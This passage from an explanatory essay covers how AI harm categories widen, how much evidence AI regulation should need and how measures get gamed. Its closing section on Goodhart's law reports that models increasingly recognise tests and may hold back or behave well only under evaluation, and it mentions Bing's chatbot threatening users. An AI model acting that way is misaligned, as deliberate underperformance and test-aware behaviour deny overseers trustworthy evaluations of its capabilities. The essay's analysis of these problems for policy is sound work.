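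| Should this experiment go ahead? | 84 | 240 | 33%, then 4% |

When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

In four more experiments with dots, Levari and colleagues tried to remove or reverse the effect. The effect persisted when they warned people that blue dots would become rarer, when they made the change abruptly, and when they told people to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people counted a narrower range of shades as blue.

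All the participants were Harvard students, and later work has found limits to the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged whether dots were blue, both with and without being told after each answer whether they were right. As blue dots became rarer, people widened their definition of "blue" when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are calling fewer dots blue and compensate, while people with feedback notice when they have wrongly called a dot blue and become more cautious.

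*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reviews other studies that found this widening in judgements of women's body size but not of men's. Social expectations may therefore matter as well as the mix of cases.

Feedback is only possible if someone has already decided which colours count as blue. The researchers did this by splitting the colour range in half, but an ethics committee or a content moderator rarely has correct answers decided in advance. A written definition with examples may not be enough to prevent widening. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people read descriptions of rounded and bumpy shapes and saw examples of each. Those who began without feedback still widened the "rounded" category as rounded shapes became rarer, while those who had already done the task with feedback did not.

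The experiments apply better to bullying or violence than to most AI harms, because they explain why a category widens only when clear cases have become rarer, which hasn't had time to happen with chatbot-related delusions. The effect could still matter when people grade AI answers. If a developer removes a model's worst answers, graders may start to flag milder ones, and the measured failure rate could stay level while the model improves.

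### Has "safety" crept?

Fearnley and Habli apply Haslam's theory to the word "safety" in AI. Any claim that a concept has widened needs a starting point, and they take theirs from safety science, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose this definition because many researchers regard AI safety as an extension of safety science, industrial standards use the definition, and people in the field broadly agree on what it means.

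The older definition of safety includes death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. In AI, safety has expanded to include systemic injustice, such as biased decisions and the erosion of democracy, and existential risk. AI researchers now also test for milder harms, such as effects on mood and emotional wellbeing.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether this is progress. They see a benefit in considering more of the ways a system can hurt people and how those risks interact. Developers may also have to explain more precisely which harms they have guarded against. But they also describe a field divided into factions and at risk of being overloaded. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking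 America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs. A vague concept of safety also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in a model as a safety improvement.

Whether a harm category seems to have widened depends largely on the baseline. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. By that definition, work on bias was always part of AI safety, and researchers who reserve the term for future catastrophes have narrowed it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundary because it affects who gets funding and whom politicians treat as experts.

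Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that safety science has other definitions. They compare standards for cars and industrial equipment with writing about AI, so their sources differ in field as well as period. The comparison shows that the fields use the word differently, but it is weaker evidence that AI researchers changed their minds. Extinction is also not clearly a new kind of harm, since it would be the worst possible harm to human health. They have a stronger case when they say that discussions of existential risk also cover the loss of human autonomy and meaning.

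They also conclude that a company that calls its model "safe" tells people very little unless it says which harms it means, and this holds whatever the baseline. A broad definition may suit a research field, which can study bias and bioweapons side by side, but a regulator who has to approve or reject a model needs a narrower one.

### Where widening happens

A category can widen when someone adds an item to a list. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects lists of AI risks in a database. The original search found 43 documents, and by December 2025 the team had added 31 more, bringing the database to 1,725 entries. The lists overlap, so this total counts some dangers more than once. The same name can also refer to different things, as when "privacy" means a model leaking its training data in one list and freedom from government surveillance in another. Slattery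 and colleagues discarded 87 entries that did not fit their definition of risk, including "Governance - Regulation", which did not explain how regulation was a risk.

Their own classification stretches the term "filter bubbles" by describing them as the result of "highly personalized AI-generated misinformation", whereas Eli Pariser was worried about software that selected real news and search results.

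People who compile lists of AI risks have good reason to add items, because readers notice a missing risk more easily than an unnecessary one. Slattery and colleagues found that only 3% of the frameworks mentioned AI welfare, and suggested that future lists might need to expand. They may be right, though some authors may have left AI welfare out on purpose.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more than 66 types of harm, whose possible victims include the dead and extraterrestrial life. Khan and Prithula tested each category by asking whether the list could still express every harm without it, and they checked the list against 16 works of science fiction. These tests can reveal gaps in the list, but an imaginary harm could pass them. Long lists do little damage as brainstorming checklists. They become a problem when people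 treat the number of entries as evidence of danger, or when a law requires companies to act on every entry.

Lowering a cut-off widens a category without adding anything to a list. Suppose 10,000 people answer a questionnaire about problematic chatbot use, and their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the average.

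| Cut-off | Share counted as cases | Cases among 10,000 people | Average score of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the average | 2.3% | 228 | 2.4 standard deviations above |
| One standard deviation above the average | 15.9% | 1,587 | 1.5 standard deviations above |

Moving the cut-off makes the problem look seven times as common, although nobody's score has changed. The typical case also becomes much milder, because about 86% of the people now counted scored below the old cut-off. A study of how badly the original 228 were doing would no longer describe most people with the label. If the cut-off had stayed at two standard deviations, everyone's score would have had to rise by one standard deviation to produce the same increase.

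Researchers can also apply an existing scale to a new object, which can produce badly misleading results. One study that used a scale in this way classified 69% of participants as addicted to their friends. The copied questions keep their original cut-off, but the evidence that high scorers suffer harm applies only to the original object. Similarly, DarkBench counted a fake news story written at the user's request as a dark pattern.

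Finally, a law can cover more than the studies behind it. South Korea's gaming curfew covered healthy young players as well as addicted ones. New York's and California's feed laws protect minors from personalised feeds, while the largest experiments tested adults and removed their access to whole platforms. A broad rule can still be sensible if it is cheap and easy to enforce, but its supporters can't cite the narrower studies as if they had tested the rule.

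### Telling growth from inflation

Researchers can judge a wider category by whether it still predicts damage, but they need to check the new members separately because the original members can raise the rate for the whole category. In the chatbot example, suppose that 30% of the original 228 cases lose a job or drop out of a course within a year, compared with 5% of everyone else. Lowering the cut-off adds 1,359 people whose rate is also 5%. The wider category then has a rate of 8.6%, still well above the 5% outside it. A researcher who compared only those two figures might conclude that the lower cut-off worked, even though the added people were at no extra risk.

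A category should also distinguish between cases. At 8.6%, more than nine in ten people with the label would not come to this harm, compared with seven in ten before. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to people who get the label. Sending them a leaflet about healthy use would be fine, but reporting them to an employer would not. At the extreme, a category includes nearly everything, such as a list of risky features that every large platform has. Such a list may describe the industry fairly, but it cannot help a regulator decide which platform to investigate first.

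It also helps to ask whether one remedy suits every harm in the category. Isolating an AI agent from the internet during tests may prevent a break-in, but it does nothing for a job applicant whom biased software has rejected. An audit of hiring rates may help the applicant but would not prevent the break-in. This is the weakest of the tests, since "illness" is a useful word even though flu and broken legs need different treatment. When a category fails it, the usual answer is to keep the broad name for general discussion and write separate definitions for measurement and law.

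These tests suit claims about damage, but some categories are defined by a wrong instead. For example, lying to a customer about how many shoes are left is wrong even if the customer is happy with the shoes. Researchers also cannot check whether a wider definition of catastrophic risk predicts catastrophes.

### What narrow categories miss

The original category may have been too narrow, though critics of concept creep can give the impression that it was correct. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common accounts of society's growing attention to harm. One, often found on the left, is that people are finally noticing suffering they used to ignore, and the other, often found on the right, is that they are becoming oversensitive. Both accounts can be true, of different categories or of different additions to the same category.

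Post-traumatic stress disorder was once defined too narrowly. In 1987 the DSM required an event "outside the range of usual human experience". Critics pointed out that rape and domestic violence traumatised people but were too common to fit that description. The next edition, in 1994, dropped the phrase.

Narrow categories in AI law have gaps too. New York's bias audits leave out age, and California's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover the July attack on Hugging Face.

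Milder cases can also add up to more harm than severe ones. Suppose 15% of the 1,359 added chatbot users lost a job or dropped out, instead of the base rate of 5%. That would be about 136 more people than expected, compared with 57 among the original 228. In the 1980s, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that many people at slightly raised risk of heart disease can produce more cases than a few at high risk. So researchers should look at people just below a cut-off as carefully as at those just above it.

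Categories can also shrink. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. In 2013 it tightened the list of events that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder, excluding, for example, most exposure through television. Internet addiction was also narrowed to gaming disorder.

"Safety" has narrowed in at least one important case, Britain's AISI. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and an early description of its work, which Fearnley and Habli quote, included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government justified the change by the need to concentrate on national security and crime, and did not argue that biased software had proved harmless.

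## How much evidence each step should need

Defining a harm category well doesn't settle how sure people should be before they act on it. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on catastrophic AI risk, and wrote that such a law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Supporters of the bill feared that there might not be enough evidence until a catastrophe happened.

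### Waiting for demonstrated harm

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several others who, like Newsom, want evidence of harm before new rules. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, said much the same about discrimination by AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to keep to existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it poses beyond that of older computer systems.

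This position is reasonable because rules cost money and legislatures are slow to repeal ones that don't work. Asking about marginal risk also stops people from blaming AI for old dangers, since a chatbot that repeats instructions from a library book adds little risk.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a skewed sample of the dangers. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, so they catch a model's open insults about a social group sooner than subtle differences in how it describes the group's members. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that killed its crew.

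Industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This example shows that demanding more evidence can be a tactic, but not that any particular demand is unreasonable. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties.

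Casper and colleagues make a more useful argument by separating substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had a law requiring incident reports, and none fully required independent assessments. California took a similar route later that year, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

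Casper and colleagues consider the cost of some unnecessary paperwork negligible. That is probably true for OpenAI, but less so for a start-up. Process rules produce evidence only if companies comply and somebody checks. New York City requires hiring audits, for example, but few employers seem to have published the results.

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 16 colleagues argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found their recommendations vague and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to industry. In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group that included many of the same people made more specific proposals in the journal *Science*. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect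 outside researchers. Companies' terms of service often forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, so researchers who test how easily this can be done can lose access or face legal action.

The two groups now agree on most of the measures that would produce evidence, but they still disagree about how long substantive rules should wait for it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest "if-then" protocols, in which people agree in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. People can then agree on the response even if they disagree about whether a danger will materialise. But somebody still has to judge whether the evidence has appeared. METR's reviewers, for example, could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

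The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explains that capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. The 2026 edition also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

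*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when a harm could be severe, but accepts that early measures rest on little evidence and are therefore more likely to backfire. DeepMind responds by deferring work on some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities, expecting safety research to speed up enough to reveal the danger in time. That may be too hopeful, since Britain's AI Security Institute expected its hardest hacking test to last much longer than it did.

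### Proof of cause

Researchers in public health faced similar arguments over tobacco and factory chemicals. In a 1965 lecture, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill suggested nine things to consider before concluding that an exposure causes a disease. As Hill, in *The Environment and Disease*, names them, they are:

- strength, or how much more common the disease is among exposed people
- consistency between studies by different people in different places
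- specificity, when the exposure is linked to one disease in particular
- temporality, meaning that the exposure came first
- biological gradient, when more exposure goes with more disease
- plausibility, or whether there is a known way for it to happen
- coherence with what else is known about the disease
- experiment, such as removing the exposure to see whether the disease declines
- analogy with similar exposures that are known to be harmful.

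The claim that social media causes depression in teenagers meets the criteria on this list only moderately well. The association is weak and varies across studies, and it is unclear which comes first, because unhappy teenagers may go online more. The analogy with slot machines offers some support, but analogies are easy to find.

Hill did not intend the list as a test that a claim must pass. *Late lessons from early warnings* points out that meeting a consideration strengthens the case for an effect, but failing to meet it is not evidence against one. For example, a chemical that causes several diseases does not meet the specificity consideration, but it is still harmful.

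Researchers need more cases to show that a product causes a condition when the condition is common. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes three chemicals, including the pregnancy drug DES, for which four to seven cases were enough for regulators to act. Two of the chemicals caused cancers so rare that even a handful of patients could hardly be a coincidence. Depression and psychosis are far more common, so a handful of depressed Instagram users or deluded ChatGPT users is weak evidence that either product caused the condition.

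Hill ended the lecture by saying that the evidence required should depend on the action. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing an oil in a factory. But Hill wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoyed.

The morning sickness example turned out to be less simple than Hill thought. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, a drug for this condition, withdrew it because of lawsuits claiming it caused birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, but the same combination of ingredients did not return to the American market until 2013.

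One of those lawsuits, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, also gave American federal courts their main test for expert testimony. In 1993 the Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears it. They can consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards exist for using it, and whether other scientists accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rules have stated explicitly that whoever calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. California has its own test, which the judge applied in the Los Angeles trial over Instagram and YouTube.

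Admitting an expert is only the start, because the jury must still decide what caused one person's injury. When *Daubert* went back to a lower court, the judges asked whether Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The reason is a simple formula. If RR is the relative risk, meaning the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else, then the chance that the exposure caused a particular exposed person's illness is roughly

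(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 teenagers who don't use an app develop an eating disorder, compared with 30 in every 10,000 who do, and that the app causes the whole difference. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5, and the app caused ten of the 30 cases among users. Without other evidence to distinguish the cases, there is a one-in-three chance that the app caused any given one. A court that requires causation to be "more likely than not" would reject all 30 claims. A regulator could conclude from the same figures that intervening might prevent a third of the cases among users.

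The formula assumes that the app only adds cases and doesn't bring forward or worsen ones that would have occurred anyway. Evidence about the individual, such as chat logs or a therapist's notes, can raise or lower the chance that the app caused that person's harm. The formula still explains why a court may be right to reject a claim about a harm that a regulator is right to act on.

### The cost of being wrong

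Hill's advice resembles an argument that philosophers call inductive risk. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner thought the answer should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

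Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis, because they can report its probability and leave the decision to others. This is a good way for scientists to advise a regulator, but the probability itself rests on earlier judgements. In 2000, Heather Douglas gave the example of studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. Counting every doubtful spot as a tumour raises more false alarms but misses fewer cancers. Researchers face the same trade-off when they set a threshold for problematic chatbot use.

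A simple rule turns the argument into numbers. Let p be the probability that a harm is real, E the share of it that a rule would prevent, L the loss if nobody does anything, and C the cost of the rule. The expected benefit is p × E × L, so the rule is worth adopting when

p × E × L > C, or p > C / (E × L)

Suppose that the loss is 100, in millions of dollars for example, and that each of three rules would prevent half of it.

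| Rule | Cost (C) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.5 | More than 1% |
| Design rule | 5 | More than 10% |
| Ban | 25 | More than 50% |

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance the harm is real should support the reporting duty and the design rule but oppose the ban. So whether there is "enough evidence" of a harm depends on which measure the evidence is meant to justify.

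E matters as much as p, though people argue about it less. A design rule that prevented only 5% of the harm would not be worth its cost even if the harm were certain. Off switches that few people find have this problem. A reporting duty is also unlikely to prevent half of the harm by itself. If it prevented 5%, the probability of harm would have to be above 10% to justify it, the same threshold as for the design rule in the table. The best argument for a reporting duty is that it improves later decisions, a benefit the formula leaves out.

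The rule also works for very large losses, up to a point. If L rises to 10,000 and E stays at one half, a design rule costing 5 needs a probability of only 0.1%, and a ban costing 100 needs 2%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. At those probabilities, both groups would support the design rule, but only the specialists would support the ban. With a large enough L, however, almost any guess at p would justify almost any measure. The objection that nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably is therefore strongest against expensive measures.

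The formula covers only a decision made today, so it leaves out the value of waiting. Take the design rule again, with a 20% chance that the harm is real. Acting now has an expected benefit of 10 and costs 5, for a net gain of 5. Suppose a year-long study would show whether the harm is real, but the delay would cut the rule's benefit in that case from 50 to 45. Legislators who waited would adopt the rule only if the harm was real, for an expected gain of 0.2 × (45 − 5), or 8. Waiting is better as long as the study costs less than 3. But if the delay would halve the benefit to 25, the expected gain from waiting would be 0.2 × (25 − 5), or 4, and acting now would be better.

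Waiting for more evidence is worth less when the harm is irreversible, such as a death, and worth more when the rule is hard to reverse, for example because a ban would drive a whole industry abroad.

The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. A gaming curfew restricts every teenager to help the few who can't stop playing. Leaving an app unregulated lets most users enjoy it while a few are badly hurt. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether either arrangement is fair.

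All these calculations require a definition of the harm, and a measure with poor construct validity gives misleading values for both p and L. The steps before a law can also do harm, and people can judge them in the same way. Raising a possible harm as a question, as Søren Østergaard did with chatbots and delusions, usually does little damage and needs only a plausible reason. Publishing a prevalence figure needs more evidence, because parents and politicians will act on it. A diagnosis can stigmatise people, and a duty to report users to emergency services can send police to the wrong home, so both require good evidence that the measure identifies the right people.

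### Precaution and false alarms

The precautionary principle is the best-known legal expression of the idea that governments may act before they have proof. Under the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The EU's treaties also base environmental policy on the principle. Neither the declaration nor the treaties specify how much evidence is enough, so a government that required a 1% probability of harm and one that required 60% could both claim to follow the principle.

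The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution is contradictory, because rules create risks too. A ban on companion chatbots might prevent some delusions but leave some lonely people worse off. This is a strong objection to precaution as a blanket rule, but it doesn't apply to the threshold formula, which weighs the risks on both sides.

Other critics, including the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, argued that governments regularly regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk was not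 real.

Four of the 88 cases met the definition. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms on which no regulator had acted, or cases in which critics had looked at too narrow a risk or mistaken a trade-off between two real dangers for a false alarm.

| False alarm | What American authorities did |
|---|---|
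| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had farmers plant extra corn for an epidemic that did not return in force |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Set out to vaccinate the whole population |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required labels warning of cancer, based on studies of rats |
| Food irradiation, late 1960s to early 1980s | Stopped approving a treatment that kills germs in food |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be genuine, which does show that many famous examples of overregulation are mislabeled. But four in 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics rather than a random sample of precautionary rules.

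The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Among the cases with a verdict, about 29 were real risks and four were false alarms, so 12% were false alarms. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the share would be about 53%. One of them now looks more likely to be harmless, because a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

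The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened some parents in Britain out of vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. A company's own withdrawal of a safe drug, such as Bendectin, would not count either. The definition also excludes rules that address a real problem but fail to reduce it, so South Korea's gaming curfew could have been useless without being a false alarm in this sense.

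*Late lessons from early warnings* gives two plausible reasons why missed dangers seem to outnumber false alarms. Scientific methods guard more carefully against reporting an effect that isn't there than against missing one that is, and short-term economic and political interests favour inaction. A further reason may be that false alarms are harder to confirm, since people lose interest in studying a product once it is off the market.

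The swine flu case shows what a better decision might have looked like. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one of them died. The strain was similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because a rare nerve disorder was more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

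The fear was reasonable given what was at stake. But one of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. Stockpiling would have cost money whether or not the flu returned, but it would have delayed vaccination, the riskiest step, until there was better evidence.

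### When the measure becomes the target

Once a law relies on a number, companies have a reason to improve the number in the cheapest way, which may not reduce the harm. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem, now known as Goodhart's law, in monetary policy in 1975. Engineers at the carmaker Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and cut the car's emissions until the test was over.

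A vendor can legally improve a hiring tool's result on New York's bias audit without getting any more women interviewed. For a tool that scores candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women do, a ratio of 0.67. The vendor could adjust the tool so that 100 women move from just below the median to just above it and 100 men move the other way, which would raise the ratio to 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of those are men, it would still interview 80 men and 20 women.

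*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that AI makes the problem worse because a model can adapt to the test without an engineer directing it to. Benchmark questions have also leaked into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, so a higher score may reflect earlier exposure to the questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could hide dangerous capabilities.

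Some results are harder to fake than others, so Gasser and colleagues go too far in thinking that all such measures inevitably decay under enough pressure. Gaming undermines evidence that a model is safe more than evidence that it is dangerous. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test has shown that it can, whereas one that fails may be unable to do it or may be holding back. A model that behaves well may do so only because it has recognised the test.

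They propose that regulators use several measures at once, since an improvement in one often makes another worse, without combining them into a single score that hides the conflict. In the New York example, a second measure based on who gets an interview would have exposed the adjustment. They also want independent reviewers to check regularly whether each measure still tracks the harm. NASA learned the value of independent checks in 1990, when the Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred pictures. Its mirror had passed inspection because the testing equipment was faulty and nobody had made an effective independent check.

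Outside reviewers need data to do this. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. This access makes gaming harder because researchers can calculate measures that the company did not know it had to satisfy. It helps less with AI models if companies can redact the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's review.

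Gasser and colleagues also want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still works. A review clause is weaker, since legislators can read the review and do nothing. An expiry date would have suited South Korea's curfew, which stayed in force for more than three years after researchers reported that it had no meaningful lasting effect.

Expiry dates also give companies regular chances to lobby against rules that work, and make it harder to plan ahead. Legislators could reduce these problems by putting the duty in a permanent law and the measure in a regulation that expires. New York City could then keep its ban on unaudited hiring tools while replacing the median test. But the city would need a new test ready before the old one lapsed, or employers would have to audit their tools without an agreed way to do it.
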